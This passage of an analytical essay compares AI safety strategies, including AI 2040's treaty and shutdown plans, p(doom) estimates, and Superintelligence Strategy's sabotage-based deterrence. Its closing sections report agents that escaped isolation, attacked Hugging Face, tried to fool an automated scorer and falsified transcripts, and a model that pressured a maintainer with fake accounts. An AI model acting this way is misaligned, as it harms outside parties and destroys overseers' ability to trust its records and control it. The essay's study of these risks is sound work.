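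The choice between A and C is less obvious for Greenblatt. If his estimate of takeover risk is about 20 percent under Plan C and at least 19 percent under Plan A, takeover is hardly any less likely with a treaty with China than with a slowdown of a few months. The two figures may not be comparable. In 2025 he published estimates for his own set of plans, also lettered from A. They ranged from a 7 percent takeover risk under Plan A, which assumed strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, to 75 percent under Plan E, which assumed almost no dedicated safety effort. The newer estimates cover clumsy attempts at Plan A as well as good ones, which could explain why none of them is close to 7 percent. Under his 2025 definition, Plan A would still be much safer than Plan C.

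He could also prefer Plan A for reasons unrelated to misalignment. AI 2040 calls Plan D "atrocious" partly because it expects companies to lose control of their AI systems, but also because a chief executive or president who kept control could become a dictator. It adds that other countries might start a world war if they saw the United States about to become all-powerful. Both dangers remain even if alignment turns out to be easy, and Plan C reduces them only a little because a few companies in one country would still reach superintelligence first and mostly in secret.

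The plan's co-authors may not all support every part of it equally. Kokotajlo recalls pushing for companies to publish all their research because he didn't trust the auditors, while some of his colleagues thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

Kokotajlo's overall p(doom) is about 70 percent. According to TIMEWELL, the consultancy where Hamamoto works, he has explained that this number refers to a catastrophe in which AI systems take control, with extinction as only one possible outcome. He gives Plan D a 30 percent chance of happening and a 90 percent risk of takeover, so it contributes 27 percentage points to the total. For the total to reach 70 percent, the takeover risk across all other futures would have to average about 61 percent. That fits his other estimates quite well, because it lies between his figures for Plan A and Plan C and he expects Plan A to be unlikely. If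 his 70 percent also includes dictatorship, as it seemed to in 2025, the average takeover risk in those other futures could be somewhat lower.

A large part of Kokotajlo's p(doom) comes from his forecast of what governments will do. If he became certain that they would attempt Plan A, his estimate of the risk of takeover would fall to 30 percent or less, without any change in his view of how hard alignment is.

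Lifland's figures imply that he puts the overall risk of takeover above 50 percent, unless he gives a lot of weight to safer options outside the table. He gives Plan D a 25 percent chance, and none of the five gives Plan A more than 15 percent. If Plan A gets the full 15 percent, the remaining 60 percent goes to plans that he thinks carry at least a 50 percent risk, and the overall risk comes to about 53 percent. The options outside the table include Plan S, which might be safer, and Plan E, which would be worse than racing.

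All five think Plan D is the most likely outcome. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors gave Plan A, "or something like it", between 5 and 20 percent. That is slightly higher than the supplement's range of 3 to 15 percent, which may reflect the looser wording. On either range, they are recommending a plan they expect not to happen. This is consistent as long as recommending the plan makes it more likely, and by Lifland's numbers even one extra percentage point would be worth a great deal.

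### The risk that remains under Plan A

In the same interview, Kokotajlo says of Plan A, "I think we say something like 15% chance of total catastrophe". That is below Lifland's 28 percent and below the lowest individual estimate of takeover under the plan, 19 percent.

He may have misremembered, since he was speaking from memory and added that different people had different answers. He may also have meant something narrower than takeover by "total catastrophe", because misaligned AI systems that took control might leave people alive. Or he may have been estimating the risk if governments carry out Plan A, while Lifland was estimating the risk if they try to. If a deal that holds carries a 15 percent risk and one that collapses is as dangerous as a race, Lifland's 28 percent corresponds to about a 78 percent chance that the deal holds. So the two men don't necessarily disagree, but 19 to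 30 percent is the better range to use for the team's estimate of takeover under Plan A.

Even 15 percent is close to the odds in Russian roulette, a comparison made in the interview. Kokotajlo's biggest worry is that regulators will mistakenly approve a dangerous AI system. He thinks this is most likely early in the deal, before the regulators and their scientific advisers have had much time to learn. His next biggest worry is that the deal will break down because of a quarrel over AI or something unrelated, such as a war over Taiwan.

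Kokotajlo accepts the risk that regulators will make a mistake because he thinks it comes with any attempt to build superintelligence. Under Plan A, regulators would have several years, could see how every company trains its systems, and would hear from rival companies with a motive to find fault. Under Plans C and D, they would have months and would depend on what the companies told them. In the worst version, the companies would regulate themselves. This is a good argument for Plan A over a faster way of building superintelligence, but not for building it in the first place. Kokotajlo accepts this, and says that people who are really afraid of such mistakes should support Plan S.

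The team has also tested its ideas in war games. Of roughly 100 games, about ten began with the United States and China interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average, though some ended badly. In one, governments restricted computing power without requiring companies to publish their research, and researchers made little progress on alignment because few could work with the AI systems. After a couple of years, a new American administration lifted the restrictions and raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Something similar happened in about one other game. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

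The games are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail than for estimating probabilities. The game with the new administration, for example, is a fairly good description of what the authors fear from Plan S. But ten games are too small a sample to estimate a probability from, and the players didn't have to bring about the agreement that most people doubt. The games also don't show how hard alignment is, because the person who plays the AI systems decides whether they are aligned.

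### Why the authors don't recommend a shutdown

AI 2040 puts the risk at 90 percent in a race and at least 19 percent in the best available slowdown. Its authors have sympathy for Plan S, a complete halt, which they say "might be better than Plan A". They prefer Plan A mainly because they expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, when a new president takes office or a government loses patience. By then, alignment researchers would have made less progress than under Plan A because they would have had only old AI systems to study, so the next race would start from a worse position.

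By Lifland's figures, Plan S is safer than Plan A only if the shutdown has at least a 63 percent chance of lasting. This assumes that a lasting shutdown carries no risk of takeover and that a collapsed one leads to a race as dangerous as Plan D, with a 75 percent risk. A 37 percent chance of collapse then gives a takeover risk of about 28 percent, roughly equal to Plan A's. If Plan A's risk were 60 percent, much higher than Lifland thinks, a shutdown would need only a 20 percent chance of lasting. How long a shutdown would last is at least as much a question about politics as about AI. AI 2040 likewise concludes that the choice between the plans depends on how durable a deal with China would be and how hard alignment is.

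Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he came to believe governments could maintain such deals for decades. He would move in the other direction if even a ten-year slowdown turned out to require trusting the Chinese Communist Party.

Alexander has other reasons for preferring Plan A. If there were a secret project, governments still developing AI openly could adjust their pace to stay ahead of it, whereas under a shutdown it would eventually overtake everyone. Plan A would also bring most of AI's economic and medical benefits while keeping AI at a level that people could probably still control. He adds that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent would continue during a long delay, though he thinks this is a reason to wait decades rather than centuries.

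AI 2040 acknowledges that Plan S has advantages. The plan is simpler, so well-meaning officials who know little about AI are less likely to get it wrong. It would also spare people most of the upheaval that Plan A would bring in the 2030s, including the loss of nearly all jobs, which Kokotajlo expects to be "bewildering and scary". Under Plan A, researchers would also keep making AI more capable throughout the period when regulators are most likely to make a mistake. For someone who thinks the first such mistake would be fatal, the objection that a shutdown might last only ten years is not very persuasive, because a ten-year delay would still be worth having.

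Under Plan A, governments can also extend the pause at the level of human experts if researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, and the plan doesn't require them to ever build superintelligence. In practice, the plans therefore differ mostly in when people would stop. They would stop in about 2030 under Plan S, with AI that can't yet do most jobs, and about five years later under Plan A, with AI that can do nearly all of them. The more capable AI could help with alignment research but would also be more dangerous if it were misaligned.

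### Domestic regulation first

In *AI 2040* the United States makes a deal with China before it seriously regulates its own companies. In late July, within a month of publication, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wished the team had reversed the order. The researcher Richard Ngo had criticised the scenario for neglecting domestic politics, among other things. Kokotajlo agreed that the team had conceded too much to the assumption, common in Washington, that America can't regulate AI until China does. Large parts of the American public already want strict rules whatever other countries do.

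He also thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already made some sacrifices. American rules might slow China as well, because Chinese companies copy American ideas, train their systems on the output of American ones, and probably benefit from espionage. There may also not be time to negotiate first. Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and in the story the deal comes a year later.

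AI Futures Project then published *How to pace the US frontier* on 5 August. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The team offered four options for domestic rules and stressed that it had spent only about a week on them.

The simplest policy is a temporary ban on making the most advanced AI systems more capable, to be used until the government has something better. A company could comply by using all its computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training.

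A more lasting rule would set minimum shares of computing power, for instance 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies have to publish. That leaves 5 percent for making AI more capable. The publication requirement matters because an inspector would find it very hard to tell safety research from other research. A company that used the 25 percent to improve its products would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat.

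Another policy would let companies use AI in their own research only if the AI had finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster an intelligence explosion was, the more this rule would slow progress. If there wasn't one, the rule would hardly affect companies, so people who doubt that one will happen might accept it. The rule would also delay AI systems becoming capable enough to sabotage research or train their successors to share their aims.

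The team's preferred option is to limit risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company creates, and the government would order companies to stay below a maximum. The team imagines assessors who put the risk of takeover at 75 percent if companies go at full speed, and a limit that could reduce it to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. If there were three leading companies, each could create a risk of roughly 1 percent a month, and together they would reach 40 percent in about seventeen months. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

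The AI Futures Project chose these numbers as an example, though the 75 percent matches Lifland's figure for Plan D. The 40 percent is lower than his 55 percent for C+, as you would expect if the rule works well, but higher than his 28 percent for Plan A, the treaty. So even a good domestic regime would leave much more risk than the treaty, and the team still wants to turn the regime into an international agreement as soon as possible. The team also admits that a risk limit would be easier to abuse than a fixed share of computing power, because companies would press the assessors for lower estimates and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

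On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. He recommended that the government require much more openness from AI companies and move computing power away from the race to automate AI research. He cited estimates that the leading companies use about half their computing power for research and development. He argued that cutting this to something like 10 percent would slow the race considerably and leave more computing power for safety research and for customers, who would pay lower prices. In July he had suggested a limit of 20 percent, which he guessed might slow progress by a quarter to a half.

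Neither recommendation requires China's agreement, and neither comes close to Plan A. They are still consistent with his 90 percent estimate for a race, because Congress could act on them soon without ruling out a treaty later. But a country that did only what he asked of the Senate would be following something like C+, and by Lifland's estimates it would still be more likely than not to lose control of its AI systems.

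## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence in place of both a race and a moratorium

In 2023 Hendrycks stated a higher p(doom) than Kokotajlo's, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published with Schmidt and Wang in March 2025, recommends deterrence. It does not call for a halt, or initially for a treaty like the one *AI 2040* later proposed. Deterrence fits Hendrycks's estimate quite well, but the paper's advice to compete hard over chips, drones and economic strength is harder to reconcile with it.

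### Hendrycks's changing estimate

Lists of p(doom) estimates still tend to put Hendrycks's above 80 percent. In 2023 he said, "my p(doom) > 80%, but it has been lower in the past," and added that it had been about 20 percent two years earlier. He did not define doom or give a time span in that statement, which is quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns against building superintelligence.

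In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen challenged the figure in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He connected it with a paper in which Hendrycks argued that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans. The paper argues mostly from competition, reasoning that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI outdo those that hold back, so the AI systems that spread are the ones that help their owners win, whether or not they are safe.

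Cowen couldn't see why Hendrycks found this so convincing without a formal model. He argued that people choose AI systems that please them and that few employers seek ruthless staff. He added that people could reward AI systems for good work and stop investing in those that perform poorly. He then asked whether he could persuade Hendrycks to lower his estimate to 79 percent.

Cowen is right that a verbal argument can't show why the answer should be 80 percent rather than 40. His point about pleasing users is weaker, because a manager may be delighted with every decision she hands to AI and still find, years later, that nobody there can run the firm without it. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues called this an "erosion of control" that happens through "small, apparently sensible decisions" rather than a coup.

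Within two weeks of the paper's release, Hendrycks put the chance of a catastrophe, or of things ending extremely poorly for everyone, at "more like 50-50", down from 80 percent some years earlier. He gave this estimate on the Lawfare podcast, in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), after Kevin Frazier asked whether he was sleeping better or worse than before. Hendrycks said that "there's more of a strategy now", but that his estimate was very uncertain and could change quickly.

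Hendrycks's estimate to compare with the paper is therefore about 50 percent. He mentioned the strategy just before giving that number but didn't say it was the reason for the change, though it could have been. If 80 percent was his estimate with no strategy, and a working strategy would lower it to 20 percent, then an even chance of the strategy working would give 50 percent. *If Anyone Builds It* distinguishes people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. Hendrycks sounds more like the second kind, and a high p(doom) of that kind is a reason to propose a policy.

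Still, an estimate that rose from 20 percent to 80 and then fell to 50 in about four years is weak evidence on its own.

### What Schmidt, Wang and the joint paper state

Neither Schmidt nor Wang appears to have publicly stated a p(doom). Hendrycks told Frazier that Schmidt coined the name "San Francisco school" for people who expect very powerful AI, perhaps within the decade. That view concerns AI's timing and power, and is compatible with almost any p(doom).

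| Author | Date | Stated probability | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | 2021, as he recalled in 2023 | About 20% | "P(doom)" | None given |
| Hendrycks | 2023 | Above 80% | "P(doom)" | None given |
| Hendrycks | March 2025 | About 50% | A catastrophe, or an extremely bad outcome for everyone | None given |
| Schmidt | – | No figure found | – | – |
| Wang | – | No figure found | – | – |
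| All three, in the paper | March 2025 | "Highly likely" | Loss of control, if people start a full-throttle intelligence recursion | None given |

The last row shows a conditional risk, and the paper gives no overall forecast. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. If progress was fast enough and didn't soon level off, the recursion would become an intelligence explosion.

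Superintelligence Strategy predicts that people would lose control of such a process, because current safeguards are only moderately reliable and nobody can rehearse its later stages without risking the disaster itself. The paper argues that researchers can't solve this problem in advance. It compares keeping control to keeping a large institution faithful to its mission, which takes continual correction, and the corrections would have to keep up with constantly changing AI systems.

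Hendrycks and colleagues want the tolerance for losing control of AI to stay near three in a million. The physicist Arthur Compton gave that figure before the first atomic test, when Robert Oppenheimer asked him what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be tolerable. They fear that governments in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

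A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Even for Plan A, the verified slowdown in *AI 2040*, the most optimistic author's estimate is 19 percent, about 60,000 times the limit. Compton's colleagues could check their risk against well-understood physics, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors describe AI research as tinkering without much theory behind it. Nobody could currently show that the risk from a recursion is anywhere near as low as three in a million, so the limit, taken literally, would forbid one for a long time.

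### How the threat of sabotage works

Suppose China learns that an American company is about to start a recursion. If the company loses control, China is in danger along with everyone else. China is also in danger if the company keeps control, because the United States may soon have military technology that China can't counter, such as a missile shield or a way to find every nuclear submarine. China therefore has a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, and the United States would have the same reason if the company were Chinese. Once both governments understand this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the two countries' position.

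They set out a ladder of measures, from the mildest to the most severe:

- Spies read the developers' messages and find out what the project is doing.
- Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with training runs, steal the model or make chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks delete code, or disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
- Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres and power plants.
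- The state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the conflict.

"Superintelligence Strategy" expects measures short of physical attack to be enough, making physical attacks "likely unnecessary". A developer could try to build its data centre underground, but construction might take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and the site could still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

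To maintain MAIM, Superintelligence Strategy recommends that governments explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They should also build large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and let rivals inspect them closely enough to distinguish a recursion from a company serving customers. An AI system might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether the site complies, which would protect commercial and military secrets. The most cooperative version of MAIM includes a joint off-switch.

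Mutual assured destruction deters nuclear attack through the threat of retaliation afterwards, while a state under MAIM acts before its rival's project is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) likens this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Developers who expect sabotage may hold back even if they could never prove who was responsible.

*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't favor a standoff that lasts for decades. Its conclusion expresses hope that growth and better relations will allow a slow recursion, with several countries supervising it and sharing the benefits. Like *AI 2040*, it supports building superintelligence eventually, but much more carefully.

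### Terrorists and rivals

Deterrence works on governments that want to survive, but terrorists may not care about survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues would limit what terrorists can get hold of. Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale, inspections to confirm that buyers still have their chips, and software that shuts down any chip moved to the wrong country. Countries would agree not to publish the weights of any AI that matches an expert virologist, since nobody could take them back. Companies would check the identity of customers who want help with dangerous biology, and would bear some legal responsibility if a customer used their AI to build a biological weapon.

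Superintelligence Strategy argues against trying to stop other superpowers from spying on American laboratories, which was Aschenbrenner's first priority. It says the attempt would take years of extreme effort and alarm China, and most American AI companies would lose their Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of their research staff. Hendrycks told Frazier that a single unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging service, would let a foreign agency see almost everything the leading companies were doing, and he didn't want the companies to secure themselves against such spying. This is at least consistent with deterrence, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to attack out of fear.

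The third part of the strategy is competitiveness. Most high-end AI chips come from Taiwan, and Hendrycks told Frazier that many forecasters give a Chinese invasion at least a 20 percent chance this decade. An invasion would deprive the United States of its main advantage over China, so he and his co-authors want Western countries to build their own chip factories. They also recommend making more drones, bringing AI into military command, and giving AI scientists easier access to visas. They think the law should require AI agents to take reasonable care, not to lie, and to act loyally towards the people they work for. Once AI does most jobs, governments could share power as well as money by giving each citizen a key to a portion of computing power that only that person could use or lease out.

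### The case against a monopoly and a moratorium

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be a disaster. They argue that a huge desert compound would be visible to satellites and easy to attack, and that a large share of its best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. In their view, China wouldn't wait quietly for the United States to either dominate it or lose control of the technology. They also list *Situational Awareness* among earlier "aggressive calls" for a strategic monopoly.

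Another reason Hendrycks gave Frazier was that competition with China had become much closer, so the United States could no longer count on a big lead. Aschenbrenner also feared that the losing side would strike first, but Superintelligence Strategy concludes from this danger that the United States should not start such a project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects a voluntary moratorium, calling it "more an aspiration than a viable plan". The major powers would stop either now or when a test shows that AI has become dangerous. The paper objects that armed forces want exactly the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt. It adds that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", and that without verification each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret and would carry on too.

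### Why a pessimist might want deterrence

As an invented example, suppose the chance that somebody starts a reckless recursion is 90 percent without deterrence and 30 percent with MAIM. For a pessimist who thinks such a recursion has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, MAIM cuts the overall risk from 72 to 24 percent, while for an optimist who puts that chance at 5 percent, it cuts the risk from 4.5 to 1.5 percent. The pessimist should therefore want MAIM even if it brings a 20 percent risk of a war as bad as extinction. The optimist should reject it if it brings more than a 3 percent risk of such a war and avoiding this catastrophe is the only benefit. Hendrycks's estimate could in this way justify a policy as frightening as mutual sabotage.

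Someone optimistic about control may still want MAIM because of what a rival would do with superintelligence. Another country's recursion threatens a government whether that country loses control or keeps it, so it makes little difference to that government whether the risk of losing control is 5 percent or 80. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the prospect of superintelligence threatens "the power of everyone not developing it", even for people who see no existential risk. The recommendation therefore depends much less on p(doom) than Aschenbrenner's or Bensinger's does, which could explain why three people who may disagree about the danger signed the same paper.

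The risk of losing control matters more to the government that is thinking of racing. If its leaders agreed that the risk was 80 percent, they would hardly need deterring, because even an attempt that nobody sabotaged would probably end in disaster. Leaders who put it at 5 percent would expect to win 19 times out of 20. MAIM is meant to give those leaders a reason to hold back even if nobody can convince them that the technology is dangerous, which makes it valuable to people who think it is.

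### The advice to compete

Hendrycks told Frazier that he doesn't expect companies to halt voluntarily. He thinks competitive pressure largely determines what they do, no matter who runs them, and he compared the more safety-minded ones to cigarette makers with a better filter. So he would let the rivalry continue but shift it to areas where one side's success doesn't threaten the other's survival, such as chips, robots and drones. He cites the Cold War as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing but stopped seeking a nuclear monopoly.

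This makes sense for someone who puts the risk at 50 percent, as long as the safer areas really are separate from the dangerous one. Chips are not separate from it, though drones mostly are. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that goes into an AI model and its performance on standard tests, and uses this to argue for keeping chips away from terrorists. By the same reasoning, a country that made many more chips could run a faster recursion if deterrence failed. Davidson later raised a similar worry about the data centres that keep growing under *AI 2040*'s Plan A.

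One possible answer is that new factories would mainly replace Taiwan's. Superintelligence Strategy argues that if China took the island, it might gain such an advantage in AI that no rival could restrain it, and the standoff would end. This is a good argument for making chips somewhere safer, but a weaker one for making as many as possible. The paper also says that a nation's economic power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has, which would be a reason to make more.

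The gradual loss of control that worried Hendrycks in 2023 is a bigger problem for the strategy. Superintelligence Strategy proposes MAIM to deal with recursion, but for the erosion of control it relies on better forecasts and on the legal duties of AI agents, which it classes under competitiveness. Yet it also says that competition erodes control. It warns that military officers who work with fast AI systems may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept", and it recommends that people approve the most serious decisions. An army that waits for approval is slower than one that doesn't, so it will be under pressure to stop waiting. Hendrycks says companies can't resist this kind of pressure, but he doesn't explain why armies could.

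How much this matters depends on where his 50 percent comes from. If most of it comes from gradual dependence on AI, MAIM leaves most of the risk in place and the advice to compete may add to it, but the strategy fits well if recursion is now the main source. He seems to have moved toward recursion. He told Frazier that most of the reduction in risk would come from relations between the United States, China and Russia, especially whether they deter each other from building superintelligence. But he didn't say he had given up the earlier argument, and the 2025 paper still cites it.

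Supporters sometimes make the strategy sound more like a race than the paper does. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy site quotes a supporter who urges policymakers to adopt it "to ensure U.S. leadership". MAIM depends on what rivals believe, and an official in Beijing might mistake leadership in chips and drones for a bid for monopoly.

### Whether the danger remains

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. They argue that a government would lose its AI programme whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. David Abecassis made a similar objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats aimed at a recursion would push governments towards less risky methods. This seems partly right, because a government that gave up only recursion would keep its data centres and customers, while one that persisted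 could lose both as its rivals escalated. But Rehman's objection still holds in the early stages of escalation, when a government risks only the training run it would have had to give up anyway.

Abecassis also worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say a recursion would take months or years, and that inspections would let governments agree on an earlier point to intervene. In the race that *AI 2040* describes, about a year passes between automated coding and superintelligence, which would be enough time to respond if rivals were watching.

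"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A rival determined to build it regardless would still have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is valuable if the main fear is a rival's dominance, but if a reckless recursion would probably kill everyone or end human control, a slower one is only a little better unless people use the delay to make it safer.

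Critics dispute whether sabotage would stop a determined rival, but even complete success would only postpone the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until countries have a system of verification. The slow, supervised recursion would come next, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe it only briefly. They say people would have to inspect the work closely, which would slow it greatly, and they list safeguards such as cutting the AI systems off from the internet and testing them for deception. They don't explain how these would reduce the risk from "highly likely" to something near three in a million. The recursion may never begin if they hold to that limit, and relaxing it to 1 percent would mean accepting more than 3,000 times the risk they say they want.

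### A treaty dismissed too quickly

The forum post *Superintelligence Strategy a pragmatic path to doom* objects that the paper treats a violent "Hot War" as the default and a peaceful moratorium as only aspirational. Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, much as analysts of nuclear deterrence did without wanting a nuclear war. Their denial is only partly convincing, because they also advise governments to build up their means of attacking AI projects. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those words better fit the attempt to dominate everyone else, and that stopping such an attempt is self-defence.

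Hendrycks and his co-authors also compare MAIM with a moratorium unevenly. They judge the moratorium in its weakest form, as a promise that nobody can check, while their version of MAIM may include inspections and a joint off-switch. Countries that can verify that nobody is running a recursion can also verify a treaty that bans one. Without that verification, MAIM has to depend on spies and is more likely to cause a war by mistake.

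Hendrycks's best defence, which he makes with Khoja, is that governments won't bother with verification until they have a strong reason to. The threat of sabotage gives them one, because a country that lets inspectors in can show that its project is harmless and avoid an attack. They think the threat also provides a way to stop a country that breaks the agreement, which a voluntary halt lacks. On this view, MAIM could lead governments to a verified slowdown, and the disagreement with Kokotajlo's team is smaller than the paper's dismissal of a moratorium suggests.

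But the argument doesn't show that governments should wait for a standoff before they negotiate. They could threaten sabotage and propose a treaty in the same month. The strategy doesn't rule this out, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent has strong reason to try both.

### Whose view the paper expresses

All three authors judge that people would probably lose control of a full-throttle recursion, but the overall risk also depends on how likely such a recursion is. Suppose all three put the risk of catastrophe at 80 percent if it happens. An author who thought it had a 5 percent chance of happening would have a p(doom) from this source of 4 percent, while one who thought it had a 60 percent chance would have a p(doom) of 48 percent. Schmidt and Wang could be anywhere in that range or outside it. Superintelligence Strategy rejects the "doomer" outlook, but defines it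 as the belief that calamity is a foregone conclusion, which Hendrycks didn't hold even when his p(doom) was 80 percent.

Hendrycks defended the competition over chips and drones when he spoke to Frazier alone, so he can't have accepted it only to get Schmidt and Wang, who had spent their careers running technology companies, to sign. The tension between the advice to compete and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe is therefore in his own position as well as in the joint one. Like his co-authors, he had ties to the industry. According to No Priors' *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence*, a podcast episode about the paper, he was an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI and to Scale AI, which Wang ran.

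## Would more time make superintelligence safer?

All three sets of authors want more time. Aschenbrenner would spend a few months of America's lead on safety, Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to hold off reckless projects for some years, and Kokotajlo's team wants a treaty that lasts a decade. The value of a delay depends on how much it lowers the risk of a misaligned takeover, and the authors disagree about that.

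### How long alignment might take

Aschenbrenner expects experiments on current systems to solve part of the alignment problem and automated researchers to solve the rest, provided developers manage the intelligence explosion well. But in the *Superalignment* chapter of Situational Awareness, he admits that AI assistants will help supervisors only up to a point, and not much if the system has invented quantum physics and its supervisor knows only Newtonian physics. He also wonders whether automated alignment research would keep up with automated capabilities research, because researchers can measure a system's abilities more clearly than its honesty.

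Kokotajlo thinks nobody could build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed. When Luisa Rodriguez asked him in the 80,000 Hours interview of July 2026 why a few months wouldn't be enough, he answered, "Are you crazy? You think you can do all this in three months?" His main reason is that the worst faults may stay hidden, because a misaligned system that understands its situation may behave well until it no longer needs to. Developers therefore can't just test, fix and test again. He also expects several changes in how companies build AI on the way to superintelligence, and thinks some of them will force developers to stop and repeat a training run. He adds that safety work itself takes time.

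Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably wouldn't solve the problem in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers working at 100 times human speed would solve it in a few years. So he and Aschenbrenner both rely on help from AI researchers, and they disagree mostly about how long it takes to get ones that people have good reason to trust.

Hendrycks and his co-authors see the danger in how fast AI systems change once they do the research themselves. They doubt that anyone can solve control in advance, so they value a slower recursion more than extra years before it starts. Suppose people need a month to find and correct a fault. If a recursion packs ten years of progress into one year, they have time for 12 rounds of correction, or one for every ten months of ordinary progress. If it takes five years, they have time for 60 rounds, or one for every two months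 of ordinary progress.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then gave two METR researchers and Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, six days on its premises to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the week of 7 to 13 July. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files they sent one another.

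The agents were taking a hacking test that required each one to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

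The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their records and reject any answer they had got by cheating. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though METR saw only small, obvious tests of the technique.

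This supports Kokotajlo's view. In the interview, a month before METR published, he argued that the break-in combined kinds of misbehaviour previously seen only separately, and that systems with longer-term goals would fail more ambitiously. The falsified records also bear on his point about hidden faults, because people rely on those records to investigate.

Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's optimism can answer that the agents were pursuing a good score, not power. Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also planned the attack in writing that people could read, and a company can remove the impossible tasks that led to it. On this reading, the July attack was the kind of early, survivable failure that developers need in order to learn.

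But fixing it might not teach them much about the failures that Kokotajlo fears. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher wrote in late 2025, argues that developers had so far met only the easy version of misalignment, in which people can still check what a system did and why. The researcher worried most about training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because these tasks reward an AI for gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 the researcher had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from such training at 20 to 25 percent, and by late 2025 companies had done very little of it. The researcher calls automated alignment research "a very good plan" but warns that a race might not leave enough time for it.

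The investigation ran into a smaller version of the same difficulty. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI services and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which by Greenblatt's account accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity in the incident. An unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of the rest, and the investigators couldn't run experiments on it. Their agreement with OpenAI also ruled out investigating how the behaviour arose in training. The findings therefore show that the problem is serious, but not whether fixing it would take three months or ten years.

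### A fault that seemed to disappear

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI. During one of its hacking tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

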